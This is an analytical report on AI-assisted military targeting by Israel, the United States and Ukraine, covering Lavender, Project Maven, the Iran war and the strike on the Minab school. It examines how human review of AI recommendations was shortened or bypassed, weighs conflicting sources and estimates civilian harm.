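Israel had lost some of its capacity for deeper checks before the war. Three people said that Unit 8200, under Yossi Sariel and other leaders, cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. An internal audit found that some language software misinterpreted key slang. In one example from the NZ Herald reprint, Hamas operatives used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the system could not distinguish this from talk about fruit, which an Arabic specialist might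 have done. The wish to speed up approval also predated the emergency of October 2023. Sariel's 2021 book described people as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, although he wrote that the decision to attack would remain a human one.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, an experiment on how American military cadets use machine advice, that the initial reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The only work they cite for this is a 2024 article by Dwoskin, apparently the Post investigation. It partly supports them, since it mentions vetting that lasted hours, but it also describes attacks without corroboration and periods when the only check was that the target was male.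 It is therefore weak evidence that B. was wrong about the 20 seconds.

The other half of their argument is stronger and does not depend on how long the check took. B. and his colleagues say the army accepted a 10% error rate, moved the threshold when it wanted more names and told officers that a fuller check was unnecessary. If they are right, a reviewer who spent 20 seconds was following instructions, and the important decision was the commanders' choice of how much error to tolerate. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch similarly told +972 Magazine that the technology is problematic but that people decide how to use it.

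### What the Israeli military says its analysts do

The military set out its procedure in IDF (2024), a statement first published in June of that year. An intelligence analyst must identify every target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. Other professionals then give their views, and an operational commander who did not identify the target decides whether to strike. Staff must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm separately for each strike.

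In this description, both tools are used only at the analyst's stage. The Gospel suggests objects for the analyst to examine, and the analyst must check the basis for each suggestion before naming the object as a target. Being in the Lavender database is not enough to make someone a target. The military says the tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors.

The IDF calls the claim that these systems autonomously select targets "completely false." The officers quoted by +972 Magazine made a different claim, that people approved the software's choices without checking them properly, and the follow-up article acknowledges that Israel was not using fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. The IDF contradicts the officers more directly when it says analysts may not rely on either tool alone, because the officers say the army gave sweeping permission to do so. The two accounts could both be true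 if units ignored the procedure, as the soldier quoted by the Post described in the Gaza division, but not if the permission came from the top. The IDF's statement refers to regulations "in force" and does not address whether a temporary order replaced them in October 2023.

The military had already replied to similar allegations in April 2024, in a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said its policy on who counts as a lawful target had not changed during the war. This need not contradict the officers either, because they agree that any Hamas fighter was a lawful target and say the military became willing to bomb junior fighters in their family homes. The military also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

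Neither reply gives figures. The military has not disclosed how many analysts reviewed targets in late 2023, how long they took, or how many suggestions they rejected. The number rejected would be the most useful figure. If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten and analysts rejected close to none of its suggestions, they were not catching its mistakes, whether they took 20 seconds or an hour. For now the public has only the military's written rules and the recollections of anonymous officers. Opinio Juris calls the accounts "partially consonant" and asks whether anyone carried out a second round of analysis after the system's initial output. The rules require it, but the officers say it often did not happen for junior suspects.

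### How many civilian deaths the rules allowed

Once officers had accepted a name, the remaining obstacle to a strike was the collateral damage estimate. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2023 that the file on a home records how many civilians a strike is likely to kill. Commanders then issue a general directive such as "Collateral Damage 5", which lets officers strike any target where five or fewer civilians are expected to die. One security official said that in his time a strike on a house marked 5 was not always approved, and was approved only if a senior commander lived there.

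The reported limits vary with the period and the rank of the target.

| Target and period | Civilian deaths reportedly accepted | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Senior militant, 2014 | 1 | Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, in NZ Herald |
| Junior militant, first weeks of the war | Up to 15 or up to 20 | Two officers, one for each figure, in +972 Magazine |
| Junior militant, after about a week | 5, later raised again | B., in +972 Magazine |
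| Low-ranking Hamas member, during the war | About 15 | Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group citing soldiers, in NZ Herald |
| Low-ranking Hamas member, during the war | 20 | The New York Times in December 2024, relayed in NZ Herald |
| Battalion or brigade commander | More than 100 on several occasions | Officers in +972 Magazine |
| Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, October 2023 | About 300 | One officer in +972 Magazine |

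+972 Magazine, Breaking the Silence and the New York Times each reported a limit of between 15 and 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior member, which makes it one of the better-supported claims about the campaign. The limit before October 7 is less certain. Mimran's figure of one civilian for a senior militant in 2014 is hard to reconcile with the account of an intelligence source who told +972 Magazine that earlier operations had accepted dozens of deaths in an attack on a senior official. Both agree that the limit rose sharply after October 7. For comparison, the American general Peter Gersten said that in the campaign against Islamic State, a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command, and that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

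A fixed limit saves time because an officer only has to compare the estimated civilian deaths with the limit instead of weighing the value of a particular man against the people around him. The officers told +972 Magazine that the military applied the limits to all suspected junior militants, regardless of importance and without case-by-case assessment, and that this helped it move quickly through Lavender's lists. The military disputes this and says that it assesses each strike individually, never by category.

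A limit on civilian deaths also protects people only if the count of civilians is accurate. B. said that in the first week officers did not really count the people in each house, because they could not tell who was at home. Two people told the Post that software estimated the number of civilians in an area from drone footage and phones connecting to cell towers. +972 Magazine reports that automated calculations of the number of non-combatants in a household were inaccurate. The choice of weapon made such errors more dangerous. Three officers said that, to save expensive bombs, the military used only unguided ones on junior suspects, which usually destroyed the whole house. The military told the Guardian that its aircraft calculate the release point of such bombs precisely and that the clear majority of its munitions are guided.

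This check did stop attacks, however. B. said that when the limit fell to five, it became very difficult to strike, because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was in it. Commanders then raised the limit again. This is the clearest example in the Israeli accounts of commanders loosening a review step that hindered the campaign, although it rests on B.'s memory alone.

The officers gave more than one motive for such changes. Asked about the security rationale, A. answered "lethality". D. saw an element of revenge in the rules, and E. called them very lenient. B. described constant pressure for targets and a painful, vindictive atmosphere after October 7, when everyone in his unit had lost people they knew. He trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Haste and the wish to hit Hamas hard both encouraged such changes, and the interviews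 do not show how much each contributed.

### Later use in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran

The officers said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating bulk lists of junior human targets to bomb in their homes. They attributed this partly to American pressure, and none of them cited stricter review as a reason. Most homes in Gaza were also already damaged or destroyed, and nearly everyone had moved, so the software could no longer reliably connect a person to a house.

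The Associated Press examined internal company data and found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI products in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the October 7 attack (Fortune, 2025). The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. These figures measure computing, not how many targets it produced or how anyone checked them. Sylvia (2025) describes a two-stage process in which the Gospel and Lavender help create profiles of targets, which the military then analyses and may strike.

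During the 2026 war with Iran, Colonel Rotem Bashi, commander of the military's largest software unit, described newer tools to the Israeli news site Ynet. In *Seconds that save lives*, he says planners build large waves of strikes with a system called Loham, which links the target bank to available aircraft, munitions and fuel. Other AI tools help to draw up attack plans and assess the damage afterwards. The article reports a pace of more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, or more than 1,000 a day. This is more than twice the rate of the first weeks in Gaza, though the article does not make clear whether the total includes American strikes.

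Ynet's only information about human review is the military's assurance that AI does not decide to open fire and that a human always makes the final decision. The assurance does not specify whether a check takes 20 seconds or five hours. As with the American strikes on Iran, the pace alone does not prove that checks were poor, since Bashi said the opening days relied on strike programmes planned in advance. The same systems supported strikes in Lebanon, but Ynet does not separately describe how staff verified targets there.

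According to Bashi's description, software now connects the target bank to the aircraft. A strike planned in Loham goes to the pilot as a mission, and staff now do complex planning in one system that they once did by phone. This should prevent some accidents, such as bombing a site while Israeli troops are there. It may also remove conversations in which someone could have questioned a target, and Bashi does not say whether the military replaced them with another check.

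## How have the United States and Ukraine used AI in targeting?

The United States first used AI in targeting to mark objects in drone video. By 2026 its Maven Smart System also compared weapons, carried strike requests up the chain of command and tracked the results. Ukraine has its own programs for sharing sightings and passing them to artillery. According to official American accounts, a person always approves the strike, but officials have said little about what that person examines before approving it.

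### From drone video to a targeting system

Project Maven began because the Pentagon had more drone video than its staff could watch. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video by 2019. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, describes how the project won approval. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy defence secretary, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

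Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause little trouble and partly because a member knew a commander there. The software reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017. It assessed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off and distracted the operators, who soon disconnected the software. The team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside them and adjust the display. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

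At this stage, people still made every judgment. Analysts watched the same video as before and could ignore the marks or switch them off, because they already had a way to work without them.

Manson also writes that the team cut corners where it could on the cybersecurity rules and internal checks it had to satisfy to get algorithms onto military computers. Cukor told people not to break the law but minded less if they broke policy. But these were checks on software, and nothing in her account suggests that the team removed checks on targets.

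Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018. Google, which had supplied algorithms, did not renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir built the interface that became the Maven Smart System. Before that, users had mostly added Maven's detections to the programs they already used to watch drone video. The new interface showed the detections alongside other intelligence on one screen, and the army began testing it for targeting in 2020.

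### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, November 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017. The Intercept published the article with Airwars, which records civilian harm and supplied the data. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) repeats the figures. The deaths are minimum counts, and the third row is calculated from the first two.

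| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. Strikes that harmed civilians became more common but not much deadlier. On these rounded figures, each killed between two and three civilians on average in both periods.

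Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that approval moved away from the White House.

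These changes alone could have produced the pattern in the table. A lower threshold permits more strikes, and a weaker standard of certainty about civilians makes harm more likely in each one. Maven may also have added strikes, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. A before-and-after count cannot separate the two causes. Researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with other strikes under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible".

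Other evidence points towards the rules. Operators disconnected Maven at first, so the later period must include some time without it. The number of strikes has also followed changes of president more closely than improvements in software. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 48 strikes during the Biden administration, when Maven was better and more widely used than in 2018. It counts 132 in 2025 alone, after Trump returned to office. American support for a local offensive against the Islamic State explains part of that rise.

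The counts are in dispute. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, whereas the military has confirmed five deaths. The new comparison gives at least 104 deaths in four years, more than the low end of Airwars' estimate for the entire campaign. Airwars left out reports it considered weak unless US forces had confirmed the deaths, so the new comparison probably includes some of those excluded reports.

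None of this evidence supports the claim that Maven made strikes safer. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Deaths per strike rose after Maven was introduced, although they might have risen further without it. Data from later years is unlikely to show whether Maven made strikes safer, because US Africa Command has stopped giving casualty assessments in its strike announcements.

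The administration's 2017 rule changes weakened the checks before a strike. But they were a policy decision made before the software arrived, so they do not fit the argument that commanders cut review because they are short of time.

### Barisha and the 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria

The attack on Barakat and his two friends during the 2019 Baghdadi raid at Barisha, Syria, is a rare case in which the public can link a specific Maven detection to a specific attack. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and human observers missed the vehicle that Maven detected about 300 metres away. According to Shabibi, Maven's role became public only with Manson's book in 2026.

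Maven detected the vehicle, and a person decided to attack it. The commander could reasonably have feared that an unexpected vehicle was bringing reinforcements during the raid. It is not publicly known what the commander saw, how long the decision took or whether anyone tried to find out who was inside. After the military rejected Barakat's claim, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's detection was correct, but because it came during a raid, it also gave the commander an urgent decision that might not otherwise have arisen.

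By 2024 the US military was more open about its use of Maven. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the command had relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. She said Maven helped to find potential targets and that people double-checked its recommendations. Her statement, as reported by Nadibaidze and colleagues, does not establish whether those people had any source of information other than Maven.

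A US strike in Iraq on February 2 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) describes him as the first civilian killed in a series of strikes that the United States acknowledged were AI-assisted. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, the military accepted only in late 2024 that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. A spokesperson later told Airwars that an internal investigation found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process".

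Moore was describing the strikes as a group, so she and the spokesperson could both be right if analysts found this target without AI. The spokesperson's answer is weaker evidence if staff do not routinely record when they use Maven, because investigators might then find no indication of AI even in a strike that began with a Maven detection.

### What the 18th Airborne Corps trials measured

In exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco reported this comparison in 2024, and it is the most quoted figure about Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls it the most striking public measure of the system's productivity.

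The comparison concerns the cell's efficiency and does not show that 20 people can review targets as well as 2,000. The exercises, which ranged from simulations to live fire against practice targets, could test how quickly a team found a target and assigned a weapon. Live fire on a practice range could not test whether the team would notice families living in a building that an old database lists as a barracks.

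Much of the reduction in staff probably came from work other than review. Cukor said in March 2026 that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If that rough estimate applied to the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. To match that in the same period, each of the 20 soldiers in the new cell would have had to do the work of three full-time analysts.

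Army leaders also hoped that Maven would enable units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting the targets they dismissed as well as those they chose. A single commander making every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each, while 20 people dividing the decisions among themselves would have 72 seconds, enough to look at an image but hardly enough to call another agency. Probasco does not report that any unit achieved this rate in combat.

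The corps kept formal approval in its exercises. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that the corps completed its approval and review process for sensitive targets within two hours. That is a good sign for anyone hoping to keep a review step and speed it up, but it does not show whether the reviewers would have caught a wrong target.

For ordinary detections, the check could be very brief. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps early in the war in Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and predicted that the work would eventually be automated. Kraus relays both remarks.

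CSIS is more confident that people remain in control. It notes that analysts are responsible for validating the labels and concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence comes mostly from demonstrations, Palantir's documents and published interviews. These show that users can reject a label, but not how often they catch a wrong one.

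### The strikes on Yemen in 2025

General Michael Kurilla, who had championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, later led US Central Command and introduced elements of the system there, according to C4ISRNET. On March 15, 2025, the command began an air campaign against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that had been attacking ships. Afterwards, Kurilla said a major lesson was that "software is a weapon", according to DefenseScoop. His remark makes it likely that Maven was used in the campaign, but it does not link the system to any particular target or show how officers checked its output.

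American forces had struck more than 1,000 Houthi targets by the end of April, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Has Struck Over 1,000 Houthi Targets in Renewed Campaign*. US Central Command (CENTCOM) said in a statement on its website that it was using detailed intelligence and minimising the risk to civilians. The Yemen Data Project, a nonprofit group, recorded 158 civilians killed and 342 injured in apparent American strikes by April 22. On April 28, a strike allegedly killed nearly 70 African migrants.

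The campaign averaged about 22 targets a day. If the reports of civilian harm are accurate, the number of targets is a weak explanation for that harm, although individual strikes may still have been rushed.

### The war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the same command began hitting targets in Iran and struck as many in 24 hours as it had in more than six weeks in Yemen.

| Campaign and period | Targets struck | Average per day |
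|---|---:|---:|
| Yemen, March 15 to the end of April 2025 | More than 1,000 | About 22 |
| Iran, first 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Iran, first 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

The last total, 13,000 targets, is a White House figure from April 8, reported in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The White House claimed that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, but the New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, put the total at just over 2,000 several days into the war, so the pace fell sharply after the opening day before it rose again.

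Observers disagree about how much of this pace to credit to Maven. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now heads Central Command, described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If the United States managed half as much in 2003, long before Maven, the tenfold increase cannot be in the total number of targets American forces can hit. It may be in the number that a staff of a given size can process. Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total was not necessarily due to AI.

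War on the Rocks, a defence website, calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This is the average interval between strikes, which matches the decision time only if officers made the decisions one after another that day. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners had prepared many of the targets beforehand. At that rate, though, no single commander could have examined each file closely that day.

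Manson's unnamed sources said that Claude, running within Maven, had become central to the operations against Iran. Anthropic was then in dispute with the Pentagon over Anthropic's limits on military use. Accounts of Claude's role differ. According to CSIS, language models appear to let users query Maven in plain language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) goes further and describes Claude as recommending targets and weapons in real time.

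An officer who asks which launchers have moved since yesterday gets information and still has to form a judgment. If the software recommends striking a particular launcher, the officer may need a reason to reject the recommendation. Neither CSIS nor GZERO Media describes how officers handled such output during the campaign. CSIS also reports an unnamed official's claim that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but it cites no test of either number.

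In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the software detects objects and a person makes the choices that follow. The user selects a target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the strike and watches the result. All of this happens in one program, so the person ordering the strike may see only the data that produced the target.

Central Command says people remain in charge. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI screens incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. He called the tools an aid to "human experts in a rigorous process". Cooper said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, according to the Czech news site natoaktual.cz. He added that AI could complete in seconds processes that once took hours or even days.

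Critics generally accept that a person approves each strike, but they worry about how the military uses the time the software saves. Analysts could spend it on verification, as Hawkins suggests, or commanders could use it to strike more targets. Cooper emphasised speed, saying in a video quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era in battlefield AI?* (2026) that the tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The number of strikes is public, but the military has not released comparable figures for verification, such as the hours analysts spent on each target or the share of proposals they rejected.

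At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Steven Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, Military Times reports.

### Ukraine's own systems and its American tips

Ukraine has found its own targets and also received targets from Maven. By May 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukrainian forces what it called "points of interest", a phrase chosen to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. These often included a potential target's elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. Kraus reports that the corps sent 70 of them on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

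The Ukrainians decided whether to fire. This arrangement could improve review, because they might send a drone to find the exact position and notice that the vehicle had left or was a wreck. It could also weaken review if each army assumed the other had already checked. Kraus does not report how many of the points the Ukrainians rejected.

Kahn and colleagues describe three of Ukraine's own systems, Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta, as decision-support systems that combine battlefield sensor data and use algorithms to make recommendations. Delta gives units a shared digital map of reported enemy and friendly positions. Kropyva runs on tablets and helps front-line troops with maps and artillery calculations. GIS Arta passes reported targets to artillery units and helps choose which unit should fire.

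Suppose a drone crew sees a Russian howitzer. The crew marks it on a shared map, where officers elsewhere can compare the mark with other reports. The software identifies a battery within range, a commander approves the mission, and the battery calculates its aim. Without the software, the information might pass through several radio calls, and the howitzer could move before anyone fired.

In this example a person identifies the howitzer, and the software speeds up communication and the choice of weapon. This is very different from the reported use of Lavender, in which software scored people and an officer might check only that the target was male. A howitzer in a field is also easier to recognise as military than a man at home. The main risks are that the howitzer is Ukrainian, that it is a decoy or that civilians are nearby. Live drone video can help detect all three, as long as someone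 keeps watching until the battery fires.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same hearing that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," and doubted that someone supervising several systems could always recognise a wrong recommendation in time to stop it.

Her warning is plausible, but it doesn't show how Ukrainian units check their targets. A decision that takes minutes could include a second look from a drone and a call to neighbouring troops, or neither. The enemy often sets the time limit, because a gun that has just fired may soon move and can shell Ukrainian positions until it does. A commander who skips a call then may be trying to save soldiers nearby. Nobody has published figures on how often commanders skip these calls or how often the target turns out to be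 wrong.

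## Why did review fail to stop the strike on the school at Minab?

An American military database still listed the school as a military facility, and the people who reviewed the target appear to have relied on that entry. On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. These figures come from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The investigation is also the fullest account of the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. Officials involved in the inquiry said that an accumulation of small decisions led to the strike, rather than a single catastrophic one.

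Other counts differ somewhat. Airwars (2026) searched dozens of sources for victims' names and recorded at least 157 dead. Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, counted 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The number of missiles is also uncertain, since Just Security describes three strikes. The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to a March article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian school week, and the Daily Herald reports that the building was full of young children.

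### What is public about the inquiry

Reuters reported on March 5 that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The research group Bellingcat identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in this war, according to The Intercept (2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran without giving evidence. In July he conceded that "it is possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was the cause, but doubted that anyone could ever say what happened. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although UN investigators have since found that it failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

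A general from outside Central Command conducted the full inquiry. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April, according to Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper told Congress on May 19 that the investigation was "coming to an end". By early July, commanders had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Three unnamed sources told Cohen that omitting this stage was unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace it, and that the delay since April reflected failures going back years.

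In mid-October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were planning to withhold the report at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is still open.

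The public account therefore depends on anonymous officials. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the inquiry, whereas CNN describes its three sources only as familiar with the decisions. Intelligence staff and commanders have reason to blame each other. Both outlets nevertheless describe an outdated record and a rush to finish the target list.

Their reports suggest four causes: wrong data, haste, misplaced reliance on Maven and an earlier decision to dismantle the civilian-harm teams. Removing any one of them might have prevented the strike, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

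### A school with a military label

The school building was part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military, until a fence went up and it became a school more than a decade ago, according to a July article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from the town. CNN's July 7 report, summarised in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, and the Los Angeles Times also describe how the site changed.

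| Date | What happened or what images showed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School and base in one compound | Harici |
| 2016 | A fence, and a separate entrance to the school | Harici |
| By 2017 | Walls and entrances apparently complete | Los Angeles Times |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Los Angeles Times |
| 2019 | A US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them | Los Angeles Times |
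| December 2025 | Dozens of children playing in the yard | Harici |

Military Times, citing Reuters, notes that the school also had its own website and was active on social media. Anyone searching for it by name could have found it, but an analyst working from a list of Guard facilities had no particular reason to search for a school.

The analyst's note from 2019 could have solved the problem, but the analyst had entered it in a tool that was not connected to the Modernized Integrated Database, from which the military develops targets. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Pentagon is replacing the central database, which dates from the 1980s and depends on manual entry, with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). The replacement was years behind schedule.

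Nobody corrected the military label. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, which may explain why a small naval site received little attention. The Decoder reports that the building nevertheless went through several reviews without anyone updating the database. In a July letter asking Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cited public reporting on the analyst's warning and wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target." If the early reviews took place in the years after 2019, the February 2026 deadline cannot explain why they failed.

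The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But pictures from 2019 should have shown the fence and the football pitch, because a commercial satellite had photographed the pitch in 2018. Either the pictures were older than reported, or the people looking at them did not recognise a school.

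Pictures of that age would also have been far older than the 90 or, at most, 180 days that the published instruction allowed for a damage estimate. The military has replaced that instruction, so the pictures' age alone does not prove that anyone broke a rule in force. But a suitable picture probably existed, because an image from December 2025 showed children in the yard and was at most 89 days old on the day of the strike.

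A correct record would almost certainly have prevented the strike, because the right code would have put the school on the no-strike list. This assumes that the missiles hit their intended target. Two missiles hit the same site, which makes a stray shot unlikely, and officials told Bloomberg that the school site was on the list of recommended targets. Some reports describe the intended target as the Guard facility next door, but the two accounts could both be true if one old record covered the entire former compound.

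### Reviewers who shared one mistake

Under the published procedure, several people should have examined the target after it left the database. No public account describes what each of them saw, but the procedure suggests how the wrong label could have passed all their checks.

A lawyer who reads that a building houses part of the Guard's navy has little reason to object to it as a military target. The code that wrongly identifies the school as a naval building also keeps it off the no-strike list. An analyst estimating collateral damage may assume that the people inside a naval facility are sailors. The crew of a ship firing a Tomahawk can't look at the building before launch.

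Adding reviewers helps much less when they all rely on the same record. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a wrong target one time in five. If they use separate sources and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it less than one time in a hundred. But if they all rely on the same database entry, an error that misleads one will probably mislead the others, and the chance that all three miss it stays close to one in five.

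Someone needed to look at the site itself. The Associated Press analysed satellite images and found features that could have identified the school as civilian, the Daily Herald reports. The journalists did this after the attack, knowing the site was a school, so their analysis probably makes the task look easier than it was for an analyst with thousands of sites to check. Even so, a football pitch and a separate street entrance should have raised doubts that the site was a naval facility.

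### The rush to finish the target list

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and that the Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on their target list. Analysts had to update records for thousands of sites and could not finish before the bombing began.

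Analysts started with mobile missile sites and aircraft that could threaten American forces, and put fixed sites lower down, International Business Times UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'* reports, citing CNN. This order made sense because a record of a launcher can be out of date within hours, while most buildings stay where they are. But a building's use can change, and some of the records that analysts left until later were more than ten years old.

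Both the old system and MARS warned users that the intelligence on these targets needed updating before use, and a target needed a senior officer's approval to go on the strike list. CNN's three sources said senior commanders approved targets despite the warnings. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. One source told CNN, "It was obviously old info" (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Another said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened (Just Security, 2026, *Early Edition*).

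This is the most direct evidence in the American case that commanders set aside a check to save time. But it comes from a single news organisation, and the many articles that repeat the claim do not independently confirm it. US officials have neither confirmed nor denied it.

The warning showed only that the information about the building was old, not that the building was a school. If hundreds of other records carried the same warning, it would have done little to help a commander pick out the dangerous one. A commander could still have ordered a quick look at recent imagery. At 15 minutes per target, 25 analysts could check current images of 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day. A full revalidation would take much longer, and the same analysts may have been busy with mobile missiles, but a short delay might have been enough to catch a site as visible as this one.

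Laurie Blank, who worked as a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office under President Biden, told Bloomberg that "Haste can lead to errors". She distinguished rushing to hit planned targets from responding to an attack, particularly when a country chooses to start the operation. Planners could argue that a surprise assault has to hit many targets at once, before people and equipment disperse, but that argument is stronger for missile launchers than for a building, which cannot move. Sailors in a real naval headquarters might well have left by the time the missiles reached Minab, about an hour into the war.

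More time alone might not have saved the school, since earlier reviewers had missed the change for several years. But if commanders had heeded the warnings and withheld the target until someone checked it against a recent image, they would probably have prevented the strike.

### What staff expected of Maven

The site entered Maven with its old classification as a Guard facility and became one of the targets recommended for the first day. Officials have not said whether the software or a person gave it that priority. They said that some personnel at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the personnel expected this.

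Maven's design may have encouraged this belief, because the system combines more than 150 data inputs and someone looking at the result could reasonably assume that any contradiction among them would come to light. But combining inputs can't reveal a contradiction if the conflicting information isn't among them, and nobody has disclosed whether Maven had access to the tool containing the 2019 note.

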